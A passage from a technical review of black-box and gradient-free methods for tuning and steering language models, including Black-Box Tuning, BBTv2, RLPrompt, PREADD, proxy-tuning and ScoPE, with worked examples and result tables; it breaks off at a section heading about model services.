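The starting point $p_0$ is the embeddings of 50 random tokens, and $A$ is a fixed table of 51,200 × 500 random numbers. For example, if the soft prompt had three numbers and the search had one variable, $p_0$ might be (1, 0, 2) and $A$ might be (0.5, −1, 0.2). Setting the variable to 2 would then give the soft prompt (2, −2, 2.4).

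The search can reach only a tiny part of the space of possible soft prompts, so it works only if that part contains good ones. Whether it does depends on the task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed for a satisfactory solution. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only 200 variables and projected them at random onto all the weights of a RoBERTa model. This achieved 90% of full tuning's performance on MRPC, a test of whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension.

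A random projection can succeed when the set of good solutions has enough dimensions. If the good solutions in a three-dimensional space form a plane, almost any random line will cross it. If they form only a line, a random line will usually miss it, but a random plane will cross it. In general, if a task fixes $k$ directions and leaves the rest free, a random subspace with at least $k$ dimensions will usually contain a solution. Real tasks only approximate this, and the solution may lie outside the range that the software searches.

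Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, later estimated the intrinsic dimension of soft prompts directly. They computed gradients at 5,000 random prompts for RoBERTa-large and measured how many independent directions the gradients covered. The estimate did not grow in proportion to prompt length and never exceeded about 250 on seven tasks, so by this measure 500 variables should be enough.

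### Choosing the next candidates

Black-Box Tuning searches with CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. The algorithm draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it:

$$z_i\sim m+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,C)$$

Here $m$ is the center of the distribution, $\sigma$ is the overall step size, and $C$ determines how far the candidates spread in each direction. Each round has three steps:

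1. The software draws 20 candidates and converts each into a soft prompt.
2. It sends each soft prompt to the model together with all the training texts, and calculates the loss from the scores that the model returns.
3. It moves the center toward the candidates with the lowest losses, widens the distribution in directions that have worked well, and adjusts the step size.

In one dimension, suppose the center is 0 and the candidates −2, −1, 1 and 3 have losses of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. If the algorithm averages the two candidates with the lowest losses, 1 and 3, the new center is 2. It chooses them by comparing losses, without calculating a slope.

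The size of the matrix $C$ is another reason to search over few variables. With 500 variables, $C$ has 250,000 entries, but with 51,200 it would have about 2.6 billion.

Each call tests one soft prompt on the whole training set, and each round tests 20 candidates, so the usual budget of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds. For a task with two classes and 16 examples of each, the model processes 256,000 texts in total. If the provider accepts large batches, one call could test all 20 candidates in a round, which would reduce the number of calls to 400 but not the amount of computation.

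The loss can be any number the user can calculate, including the error rate. But the error rate on 32 texts has only 33 possible values, so many candidate prompts have the same loss. Sun and colleagues got much better results with losses based on the model's scores for the label words, such as "great" and "bad".

### Results with 16 examples per class

The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy in percent, except for MRPC, where it shows the F1 score, which accounts for both missed paraphrases and false alarms. "Template alone" means a written template such as "It was …" with no trained vectors. Prompt tuning and Black-Box Tuning used the same templates.

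| Task | Template alone | Prompt tuning | Full tuning | Black-Box Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.8 | 68.2 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 89.7 | 61.0 | 91.8 | 91.5 |
| AGNews (4 topics) | 77.0 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 41.3 | 87.8 | 98.0 | 87.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 67.4 | 51.6 | 77.4 | 61.6 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 31.1 | 36.1 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
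| RTE (the same, with two answers) | 51.6 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 52.6 |
| Average | 62.6 | 63.5 | 78.9 | 73.0 |

Black-Box Tuning did well on sentiment, but full tuning scored higher on six of the seven tasks, though only slightly on Yelp. On RTE, Black-Box Tuning did little better than guessing. It also used 20,000 calls on DBPedia instead of the usual 8,000. With 8,000, its accuracy there was only 80.0%, which lowers its average across the seven tasks to 71.9%.

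Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that their method beats full tuning, with an average of 83.9%. To reach that average, they started the search on the last three tasks from a soft prompt trained with gradients on MNLI, a large dataset for almost the same task as SNLI. This raised the SNLI score from 46.6% to 83.8%. Full tuning did not have the MNLI data, so the comparison is weak evidence for the search itself. Prompt tuning from the same starting point is a fairer comparison. It reached only 64.6% on SNLI, but the two methods were within two points of each other on MRPC and RTE.

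The few-shot design favors a small search in two ways. All the training texts fit into one call, so a given soft prompt always gets the same loss and CMA-ES can compare candidates without noise. A search over 500 variables may also overfit less than training 51,200 numbers on 32 texts. Sun and colleagues suspect that prompt tuning overfitted, and its scores on reviews, which were worse than those of the template alone, support this. With 64 examples per class, gradient training learned the training data faster than the search did, but it was slightly worse on new film reviews and better on new AGNews articles.

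The search and prompt tuning had similar computing requirements. On SST-2, the search took 10.1 minutes and 3.0 gigabytes of server memory, compared with 15.9 minutes and 5.3 gigabytes for prompt tuning. Sun and colleagues estimate that a gradient step takes about three times as much computation as testing one candidate, so 8,000 calls take as much computation as about 2,700 gradient steps.

### What "black-box" means here

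Here, "black-box" means vector-input access and score access, since the interface has to accept soft prompts and return logits. On SST-2, for example, the server returns only two scores per text, one for each label word, for a total of 0.25 kilobytes per call. The experiments ran an open model on the researchers' own graphics card, so they did not show that any commercial service could support the method.

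Sun and colleagues count an upload of 6 kilobytes per call, of which 2 kilobytes are the 500 search variables. This figure assumes a specialized service that stores the table $A$ and does the projection itself. With an ordinary interface for embeddings, the user would have to upload the whole soft prompt, which is about 205 kilobytes per call, or a still manageable 1.6 gigabytes over the full search.

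### Searching at every layer

In *BBTv2*, Sun, He and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the dependence on a gradient-trained starting point. Their method inserts 50 trained vectors at each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers, about 1.2 million numbers in total. Searching through one random projection for all layers gave no positive results, so they gave each layer its own projection and its own 500 variables, for a total of 12,000 variables.

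BBTv2 optimizes the vectors one layer at a time, from bottom to top, and then starts again. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the layers, which BBTv2 treats as independent. This is an approximation, because what a layer adds depends on the output of the layers below. Optimizing each layer separately also divides the budget, leaving about 333 of the 8,000 calls for each layer.

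BBTv2 averaged 79.0% on the seven tasks without using gradients at any stage, compared with 78.9% for full tuning. Most of the improvement came from tasks where the original method had struggled. DBPedia rose from 80.0% to 93.6% with the same budget, and MRPC from 61.6 to 77.0. On GPT-2 large, BBTv2 classified film reviews with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the original method. On a Chinese model with 11 billion parameters, it matched full tuning on two tasks.

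*Make Prompt-based Black-Box Tuning Colorful* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023) raised the average to 81.3%. It added a second search algorithm for fine adjustments, used several label words per class, and started with a written instruction and a well-chosen example. On three tasks, removing the instruction and example lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

*BBTv2* describes its method as "pure black-box", which is accurate only in that the method needs no gradients. It needs more than vector-input access, because the server has to insert the user's vectors at every layer. The method also scales its random projections to match the spread of the model's embeddings and internal vectors, and a user with an ordinary interface could learn that spread only from the provider.

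### Searching without a random projection

Even when the intrinsic dimension is low, a random projection may miss the best soft prompts. To test this, Cai and colleagues shortened the soft prompt to five virtual tokens so that CMA-ES could also search all 5,120 numbers. With 10,000 evaluations each, the full search found a lower training loss than the 500-variable search on all seven tasks. The difference hardly mattered on some tasks. On SST-2, for example, the losses were 0.005 and 0.010, which correspond to probabilities of about 99.5% and 99.0% for the correct answer.

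They also found that the distance between the two solutions was about 1.4 times the distance from the starting point to the full-search solution, and concluded that improving the projected solution could take more effort than starting again. But two solutions equally far from the starting point, in perpendicular directions, would be separated by about 1.4 times that distance (the square root of 2). Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the ratio shows that the searches found different solutions, not that the projected one would be hard to improve.

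For longer soft prompts, Cai and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with simpler algorithms that do not need its large covariance matrix. Their main change was to adapt the step size as if there were 500 variables instead of 51,200, which makes adaptation about ten times faster. These algorithms matched Black-Box Tuning's training loss on most tasks but had slightly lower test scores on five of the seven. Black-Box Tuning's random projection may therefore help prevent overfitting.

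Another addition to the loss solved much of this problem. The usual loss only compares the label words with each other. If "great" has a probability of 0.02 and "terrible" 0.01, the loss treats "great" as having a probability of 67%, although words other than these two have a combined probability of 97%. Cai and colleagues added a penalty for probability assigned to other words, and accuracy on SST-2 rose to 90.4%, compared with 88.0% for Black-Box Tuning. They report the best of five penalty strengths for each task, which favors their method, but a strength of 1 on every task would still have beaten Black-Box Tuning on six of the seven.

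A different approach estimates the gradient from losses alone. The software moves all the numbers a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, then the same distance the opposite way:

$$\hat g=\frac{\mathcal L(p+\epsilon u)-\mathcal L(p-\epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}\,u$$

If the losses are 0.69 and 0.71 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the slope along $u$ is −1, so the software moves the soft prompt in the direction of $u$. Each estimate takes two runs of the model, however many numbers there are, but covers only one direction. *ZIP* (2025) notes that such methods can be noisy and slow when there are many numbers to train.

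*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) applied this approach to full tuning, LoRA and prefix-tuning. The method often matched ordinary fine-tuning and used as little as one-twelfth of the memory on a 13-billion-parameter model, but it needed many more training steps. It could also directly optimize accuracy and F1, which have no useful gradient. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) uses estimated gradients to adjust the embeddings of a prompt that contains worked examples. Like Black-Box Tuning, it requires only vector-input and score access.

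### Learning from the answers alone

Shen, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*, removed the need for scores as well. In their strictest setting, the model returns only its chosen label for each text. CMA-ES often got stuck there, so they used a method that keeps a whole group of candidates:

1. The software draws random candidates until it has 100 whose error rate on the training texts is below a threshold.
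2. It lowers the threshold by one mistake.
3. It picks candidates from the group, changes them slightly at random, and keeps those that meet the new threshold, until it again has 100.
4. It repeats the last two steps, and the final 100 soft prompts vote on each new text.

The label-only method averaged 70.1%, compared with 72.9% for Shen and colleagues' own run of Black-Box Tuning. The real gap is probably wider. The label-only method's F1 score on MRPC was 80.8, higher than full tuning, but about 68% of the test pairs are paraphrases, so answering "yes" every time would score about 81. Without MRPC, the averages are 68.3% and 72.4%. The largest loss was on DBPedia, where the label-only method reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for Black-Box Tuning. Its voting step also requires 100 runs of the model for each new text.

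The table compares the methods' requirements and their average scores on the same seven tasks:

| Method | What the server must accept | What it must return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Tuning, 8,000 calls | Vectors at the input | Scores for the label words | 71.9 |
| BBTv2 | Vectors at every layer | Scores for the label words | 79.0 |
| BBTv2 with the 2023 additions | Vectors at every layer | Scores for the label words | 81.3 |
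| Label-only search | Vectors at the input | The chosen label | 70.1 |

All of them need an entrance for vectors, so a user with text-only access has to search over real words instead.

### Could the search control generated text?

No published experiment seems to use gradient-free search to find a soft prompt that controls the sentiment, topic or toxicity of generated text. Sun and colleagues left generative models for future work, and *BBTv2* lists generation as under-explored. Later studies, including *Stochastic Subspace Descent Accelerated via Bi-fidelity Line Search* (2025) and the 2026 tests by Cai and colleagues, have mostly stayed with classification.

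The closest examples come from other fields. *Gradient-Free Textual Inversion* (2023) uses CMA-ES to find the embedding of a new word for an image generator. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses CMA-ES to change the style in which a model acts, based on one score for each complete attempt. A classifier's score for a finished text could guide a search in the same way. However, the 2026 study searches over adapter parameters, which requires permission to modify the model.

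A search for soft prompts that control an attribute could use either of two scores. The one that requires less computation is the ordinary prefix-tuning loss on existing texts with the attribute. Qian and colleagues got useful prefixes with 24 training texts. With that many, 8,000 calls would process 192,000 texts, fewer than the SST-2 search did. The loss would also be free of noise, but the interface would have to return the probability of every token in those texts.

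The other option is to generate texts with each candidate and classify them on the user's own computer. The service then has to return only text, but the score becomes noisy. If a soft prompt produces positive text a fraction $r$ of the time, an estimate from $n$ texts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The table shows what this means for a search over 8,000 candidates if $r$ is 0.7 and each text has 50 tokens:

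| Texts per candidate | Standard error | Texts in total | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 800,000 | 40 million |
| 640 | 1.8 points | 5.1 million | 256 million |

If the service returns one text per call, the third column is also the number of calls. Reliably distinguishing a candidate that produces 75% positive texts from one that produces 70% takes about 640 texts from each. The search may manage with fewer, since CMA-ES averages over several good candidates and does not have to rank every pair correctly. Using the classifier's probability instead of its yes-or-no label would also reduce the noise. But *BBTv2* attributes the success of CMA-ES partly to low noise and expects noisier settings to need other algorithms, so it is uncertain how few texts would be enough.

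At 100 texts per candidate, the search would be slow but not prohibitively expensive. Generating 800,000 texts one after another would take about six days at the 0.64 seconds per completion that Qian and colleagues measured with GPT-2 medium, and parallel requests would shorten this. Counting 50 virtual tokens and a ten-token text prompt for each text, the model would process about 88 million tokens, which would cost $88 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million. The score would also have to include fluency, which the user could measure with a small open model, without further access to the base model.

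## 2022 to 2026: control through interfaces that accept only text

A user who can send only text to a model cannot use a trained vector, but can search for a better prompt, adjust the probabilities the service returns, or edit the text as the model writes it. Adjusting probabilities requires access to the model's scores, while editing and some kinds of prompt search need only text.

### Searching for real words

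Black-Box Tuning finds a soft prompt without gradients, but the service still has to accept vectors. Diao and colleagues developed a method called BDPL (black-box discrete prompt learning) that searches for real words instead. It keeps a table of probabilities on the user's computer, with a row for each of 50 prompt positions and a column for each of 100 candidate words and phrases from the training texts. The software draws several prompts from the table, puts each in front of the training texts, and computes the loss from the label probabilities that the service returns. It then updates each row $p_i$:

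$$p_i\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}\Bigl(p_i-\frac{\eta}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}(L_k-\bar L)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i^{(k)})\Bigr)$$

Here $I$ is the number of prompts drawn, $L_k$ is the loss of prompt $k$, $\bar L$ is the average loss, $t_i^{(k)}$ is the word at position $i$ in prompt $k$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The function "proj" keeps each row a valid set of probabilities. This policy gradient makes a word more likely if prompts containing it had below-average losses. The gradient is taken only with respect to the table, so the software needs no gradients from the model.

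Suppose a position has two candidate words, each with a probability of 0.5. A prompt with the first word has a loss of 0.4, and a prompt with the second has a loss of 0.8. The average loss is 0.6, and the rule gives a gradient of −0.8 for the first word and 0.8 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first word's probability rises to 0.58 and the second's falls to 0.42.

Diao and colleagues ran BDPL on GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, using a few labelled examples for each of 11 classification tasks. BDPL averaged 55.0 with Davinci, the largest version, compared with 44.0 for a handwritten prompt, 49.8 for a prompt containing examples, and 57.2 for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI charged $161.50 for BDPL, $206.10 for the prompt with examples, and $423.20 for fine-tuning. These results are direct evidence that a customer of a commercial service can learn from labelled data without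 access to the model's vectors or gradients, although only for classification.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, trained a small network to write the prompt one token at a time. The network is a frozen 82-million-parameter GPT-2 with 3.1 million added weights. Training adjusts those weights, $\theta$, to maximize a reward $R$ for the output that the steered model produces from the prompt $\hat z$ and the input $x$:

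$$\max_\theta R\bigl(y_{LM}(\hat z,x)\bigr),\qquad \hat z\sim\prod_t\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

They used soft Q-learning instead of an ordinary policy gradient, treating the network's score for each token as an estimate of the reward to come. Since some inputs are easier than others, the software subtracts the average reward for an input from each prompt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four prompts receive rewards of 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an easy sentence and 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a hard one, the best prompt's normalized reward is 1.34 in both cases.

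With 16 examples per class, RLPrompt's five-token prompts gave RoBERTa-large an average accuracy of 75.8% on seven classification tasks, compared with 74.7% for Black-Box Tuning, 69.5% for full tuning and 69.2% for gradient-trained soft prompts. Diao and colleagues tested the same model on 11 tasks, only one of which was among those seven. Black-Box Tuning scored 43.1, RLPrompt 43.3, BDPL 45.8, trained vectors at every layer 45.9 and full tuning 51.5. A good hard prompt can therefore match trained vectors when labelled examples are scarce.

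The prompts rarely make sense to a reader. For example, RLPrompt found the prompt "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for changing the sentiment of a sentence. Some prompts still worked on other models, unlike most soft prompts. A two-token prompt found with RoBERTa-base classified film reviews with 88.2% accuracy on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large. Others transferred badly, and prompts found with the smallest RoBERTa scored only about 60% on most GPT-2 models. A user could search with little compute on a small open model but would have to test the result on the service.

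### Strengthening a written prefix

A service that returns next-token probabilities also lets the user make a written instruction stronger. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, ran the same model with and without a written prefix $r$ and exaggerated the difference:

$$P'(x_{t+1})\propto P(x_{t+1}\mid r,x_{\le t})^{\alpha}\,P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary prompting. A larger value strengthens the prefix's effect, and a negative one steers the output away from it. Ma and colleagues used the same arithmetic to subtract a general trained prefix from a specific one, but here both runs use only text.

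Suppose the text so far is "The book is" and a prefix asking for positive text raises the probability of "good" from 0.05 to 0.10. With $\alpha=2$, the new weight of "good" is $0.10^2/0.05=0.20$. If the prefix lowers "dull" from 0.04 to 0.02, its new weight is $0.02^2/0.04=0.01$. "Good" is then 20 times as likely as "dull", compared with five times under ordinary prompting. A word with a probability of 0.1 in both runs keeps a weight of 0.1. The software then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

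Pei and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. They gave it the first 32 tokens of 2,000 IMDb reviews and asked for continuations with the opposite sentiment. FUDGE, the other method in the table, adjusts next-token probabilities with a separately trained classifier. The table shows success rates in percent, with perplexity in brackets:

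| Method | Positive review to negative | Negative review to positive |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.8 (51) | 14.1 (50) |
| Written prefix | 30.7 (54) | 36.5 (51) |
| FUDGE | 53.2 (25) | 55.1 (23) |
| PREADD, $\alpha=2$ | 63.1 (68) | 62.4 (67) |

PREADD needed no labelled data and roughly doubled the effect of the same written prefix, but perplexity rose by about 30% and the continuations were less similar in meaning to the prompts. FUDGE had low perplexity because it discarded unlikely tokens, which the other methods did not do. In PREADD, values of $\alpha$ above about 2.5 tended to produce nonsense.

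Subtracting a prefix was especially useful against toxicity. On the most toxic prompts, an instruction to avoid toxic text raised the average toxicity score from 0.375 to 0.441. When PREADD instead subtracted the effect of a prefix that introduces toxic text, the score fell to 0.299. Human judges found 43.8% of PREADD's continuations toxic, down from 56.0% without steering. A model trained to follow instructions would probably respond better to the direct instruction, so PREADD's advantage may be smaller on current services.

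### Adding the scores of a small open model

PREADD cannot learn from labelled texts. Proxy-tuning, which *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) introduced, can do so through a small open model that the user tunes. At each step, the software adds the effect of that tuning to the large model's logits:

$$s=s_{\text{large}}+\bigl(s_{\text{small, tuned}}-s_{\text{small, untuned}}\bigr)$$

If the large model gives "good" a logit of 3, and tuning raised the small model's logit from 2 to 4, the combined logit is 3 + (4 − 2) = 5. In principle, the tuned version could be the small model with a trained prefix, which would then steer the closed model indirectly.

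The models must share a vocabulary, but they need not belong to the same family. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* points out that the tokenizers of closed models, including GPT-4, are often public. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applied the method to bytes instead of tokens, so it can combine models with different vocabularies. Its proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently did better than both the untuned large model and the small tuned model.

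Proxy-tuning trains the small model without regard to the large one that it will later correct. A variant called Consistent Proxy Tuning (CPT) includes the large model's logits in the training loss:

$$L\bigl(s_{\text{small, tuned}}+\alpha(s_{\text{large}}-s_{\text{small, untuned}}),\,y\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. This requires a call to the service for every training example. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replaced most of these calls with predictions. Their method, GP-filter, selects about 1% of the examples, chosen to differ from one another, and asks the service for their logits. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values at new points from nearby known ones and also estimates its own uncertainty. During training, the software calls the service only when that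 uncertainty is high.

The tests covered 11 classification and question-answering tasks, with Llama 2 13B standing in for the closed model and Llama 2 7B as the small one. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 86.9%, compared with 86.4% for CPT and 84.9% for proxy-tuning. The method needed 1.38% of CPT's training calls. But the small model alone scored 85.3% after full tuning, so adding the large model improved accuracy by only about 1.6 points.

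Xie and colleagues also ran the method on a closed model, Qwen-Plus, whose interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They used RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The answers "yes" and "no" were almost always among the five tokens. With 31 training calls and a tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, accuracy rose from 90.91% to 93.45%, or seven more correct answers out of 275. The tuned Qwen3 alone scored 92.36%, and putting ten examples in the prompt gave 91.64%. The method can therefore run through a restricted interface, but the accuracy gain could easily be chance.

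Having only the top five probabilities is a more serious limit for steering text than for answering yes/no questions, which have two acceptable answers. A sentence can continue in many ways, and the words that would change its sentiment may not be among the five. The software could still rerank those five, but it could not add a sixth word without guessing its probability.

Steering by scores also takes many requests, because the user has to choose each token before the service can score the next. Without special support from the service, a 50-token continuation takes 50 requests with proxy-tuning and 100 with PREADD, which needs two sets of scores per token. Each request repeats the text so far, so with a ten-token prompt, the 50 proxy-tuning requests send 1,725 input tokens in total, compared with ten for an ordinary request.

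### Searching when the service returns only text

The classification searches above use label probabilities, but RLPrompt can also work from text alone. Deng and colleagues showed this on Yelp reviews, where the model had to reverse a sentence's sentiment but otherwise keep its meaning. Their reward added a classifier's score for the new sentiment to a measure of how much of the meaning remained. The classifier and the meaning measure can both run on the user's own computer, so the steered model needs to return only text.

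For each sentence, GPT-2 XL generated 32 versions, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. The scores are out of 100:

| Prompt | Meaning kept | Intended sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| Five random tokens | 39.6 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| Handwritten | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| RLPrompt | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 |

The sentiment score was above 93 even without a prompt, so choosing the best of 32 versions accounts for the sentiment control. The prompt search helped the model keep the original meaning. When the prompt itself had to be fluent, the search produced prompts such as "I love my life (", and the score for keeping the meaning fell to 52.4.

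This search can use any property that a program can score, but it requires generating many texts. Training a prompt to make GPT-2 XL turn negative sentences into positive ones took 12,000 steps, with two sentences per step and four prompts per sentence, which meant generating at least 96,000 sentences. After training, the user needs only the five-token prompt, although this test also relied on generating 32 versions of each sentence.

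### Asking for the attribute in words

The simplest option is to ask for the attribute directly. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, a written instruction to Llama 2 controlled sentiment almost as well as the best trained prefixes did on GPT-2. Instructions worked less well for topic, where Llama 2 scored 55.6% and Falcon 45.9%, compared with 84.3% for Prior CTG, which uses trained prefixes. When texts needed both the right sentiment and the right topic, Llama 2 scored 48.4%, Falcon 29.3% and Prior CTG 53.9%.

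The gap on topics may partly reflect how topics were measured. The classifiers had learned topics from AGNews, a common source of training data for topic prefixes, and the word "World" or "Business" alone doesn't tell a model how that dataset defines the topic. Written instructions can also work much better, as they did when Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT an instruction with examples.

However, examples do not always help. Adding two examples to the instruction lowered Llama 2's sentiment score from 90.7% to 82.1% and its score for getting both attributes right from 48.4% to 39.3%. A prompt can also hold only a limited number of examples, while a prefix can be trained on thousands of texts.

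### Editing the text as the model writes it

Yu and colleagues' method, ScoPE, uses a large labelled dataset to train a separate editor, so it needs only text access to the language model. The language model generates a short block of tokens, the editor replaces some of them with words that better fit the attribute, and the language model continues from the edited text. For example, if a text about music should become a camera review, the editor might change "album" to "lens", which makes the language model more likely to continue about cameras.

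The editor is a masked language model, a type of model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Training begins by fine-tuning it on texts with the attribute. A copy of this model then scores each token by how well it fits its context, with an added term to discourage repetition and, optionally, a sentiment classifier's score. The editor learns to increase the score $s$ at each position it changes:

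$$J_t=\sum_{\hat y_t}p_\theta(\hat y_t)\,d_t,\qquad d_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the token stays the same}\\ s_t(\text{edited})-s_t(\text{original})&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If "album" scores 4 and "lens" would score 9, the difference is 5, and training makes that replacement more likely. If "guitar" would score 3, the difference is −1, and training makes that replacement less likely. The software computes gradients for the editor but not for the model that writes the text.

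Yu and colleagues tried to turn the openings of four kinds of Amazon review into camera reviews. They measured control with MAUVE, which rates the similarity between generated and real camera reviews from 0 to 1. These are averages over the four kinds of opening:

| Model and method | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002, no steering | 0.29 | 26.1 |
| davinci-002, ScoPE | 0.84 | 17.1 |
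| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no steering | 0.08 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, written instruction | 0.23 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ScoPE | 0.22 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, both | 0.38 | 6.9 |

On davinci-002, a model without instruction training, ScoPE greatly improved control. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred ScoPE's texts for control in 83% to 90% of comparisons and for fluency in 61% to 82%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the editor alone did no better than an instruction, but combining them worked clearly better than either alone. MAUVE measures how closely texts match Amazon reviews in style as well as subject, so some of this gain may come from the editor imitating the training texts.

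A more direct test of control used GPT-2 XL to generate text with a given sentiment. With a sentiment classifier in its score, ScoPE produced positive text from negative openings 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.8% for DExperts and 45.6% for GeDi. It produced negative text from positive openings 81.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% for DExperts and 74.9% for GeDi. These success rates come from a second classifier that was not used to train the editor. ScoPE's perplexity was about 13 in both tests, while the other two methods ranged from 45 to 124.

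Editors for different attributes interfere with each other much as prefixes do. On davinci-002, a single editor trained for both positive sentiment and the topic of cameras made 74.1% of the continuations of negative openings positive. Applying two separately trained editors one after the other made 48.0% positive, and mixing their predictions made 28.2% positive. Without editing, 8.1% were positive.

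ScoPE can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them, and training becomes unstable when the opening is very different from the target. It needs one request per block instead of one per token, so a 50-token text in blocks of ten would take five requests. The service must also be able to continue a text the user has altered.

### Prompts found with an open model's gradients

A user could also use full access to an open model to find a hard prompt, then send that prompt to a closed model. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) carried out the first of these steps in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, aiming to reduce three unwanted behaviors: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion), false answers, and a preference for short-term rewards.

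Their method first computes a direction $v$ as activation steering does, from the difference between average activations with and without the behavior. It then searches for an eight-token prompt $t$ whose activation $e(t)$ points the other way:

$$\mathcal L(t)=-\frac{e(t)\cdot v}{\lVert e(t)\rVert}-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H_i$$

The second term penalizes improbable prompts. In it, $H_i$ is the loss on token $i$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $v$ is (1, 0), the first term is −0.6 for an activation of (3, 4) and 0.6 for (−3, 4), and the higher value is better. The search uses gradients to find promising replacements for each token and keeps those that improve the total.

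One version, RESGA, uses the activations directly. The other, SAEGA, builds the direction from features that a second network has extracted from the activations, each of which tends to represent one concept. The table shows how often the models chose the unwanted answer, in percent. The last column averages all three behaviors on all three models:

| Method | Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B | Average of nine tests |
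|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 62.4 |
| Written instruction | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 55.5 |
| Activation steering | 54.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 56.1 |
| ProTeGi | 54.8 | 56.1 | 71.5 | 47.4 |
| RESGA | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 45.8 |
| SAEGA | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 | 46.4 |

The sycophancy results look better than they are. Saini and colleagues treat 50% as neutral, but a model that chose answers at random would also score 50%. The sycophantic answer was often labeled "A", and some of the prompts that RESGA found contained the letter "b", which made the model more likely to answer "B".

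They did not test whether a prompt found on one model works on another, and they list this as future work. So there is no evidence yet that these prompts would steer a closed model, and transfer between small models in RLPrompt's classification tests is only weak support for the idea. The prompts they found are also hard to interpret. One that reduced sycophancy in Llama began "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher".

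The comparison with ProTeGi also suggests that gradients improve results little. In ProTeGi, GPT-4o critiques and rewrites the current prompt, and the search keeps the versions that work best. ProTeGi needs no gradients from the steered model, so a user could run it directly on a closed service. On average, it came within two points of both gradient-based methods.

### Choosing a method, and what a prefix would add

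The table compares the methods' practical requirements. The number of requests is for a 50-token text, after any training or search:

| Method | The service must return | Requests | Use of labelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Text | 1 | A few can go in the prompt |
| Searched hard prompt | Text, and sometimes scores during the search | 1 | They guide the search |
| ScoPE | Text | 1 per block | They train the editor |
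| PREADD | Scores for every token | 100 | It needs none |
| Proxy-tuning | Scores for every token | 50 | They train the small model |

For a service with a capable chat model, a written instruction is the obvious place to start, because it needs almost no extra resources and keeps the text fluent. If it fails and the user has labelled data, they can search for a better prompt, which adds no requests per text once the search is done. ScoPE can learn from more data than a prompt can hold, but it needs a separate editor. PREADD and proxy-tuning let the user adjust the strength of control directly, but they need many more requests. PREADD also made the text less fluent.

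A trained prefix can store far more information than any of these prompts. BDPL chooses each of 50 words from 100 candidates, or about 330 bits, while a ten-position prefix for GPT-2 medium has 491,520 adjustable numbers. The extra capacity made no difference in Diao and colleagues' classification tests, which used only a few labelled examples. It should be more useful with thousands of examples, but none of these studies compared a searched hard prompt with a trained prefix for controlling sentiment or topic.

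The proxy model and ScoPE's editor can also store a lot of training data, but they work outside the base model. A prefix changes the base model's calculation at every layer and needs only one ordinary request per text. In Radevski and colleagues' tests, combining trained vectors with written instructions beat instructions alone on all eight models, but a user who can send only text cannot combine the two.

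## 2025 and 2026: which model services accept trained vectors

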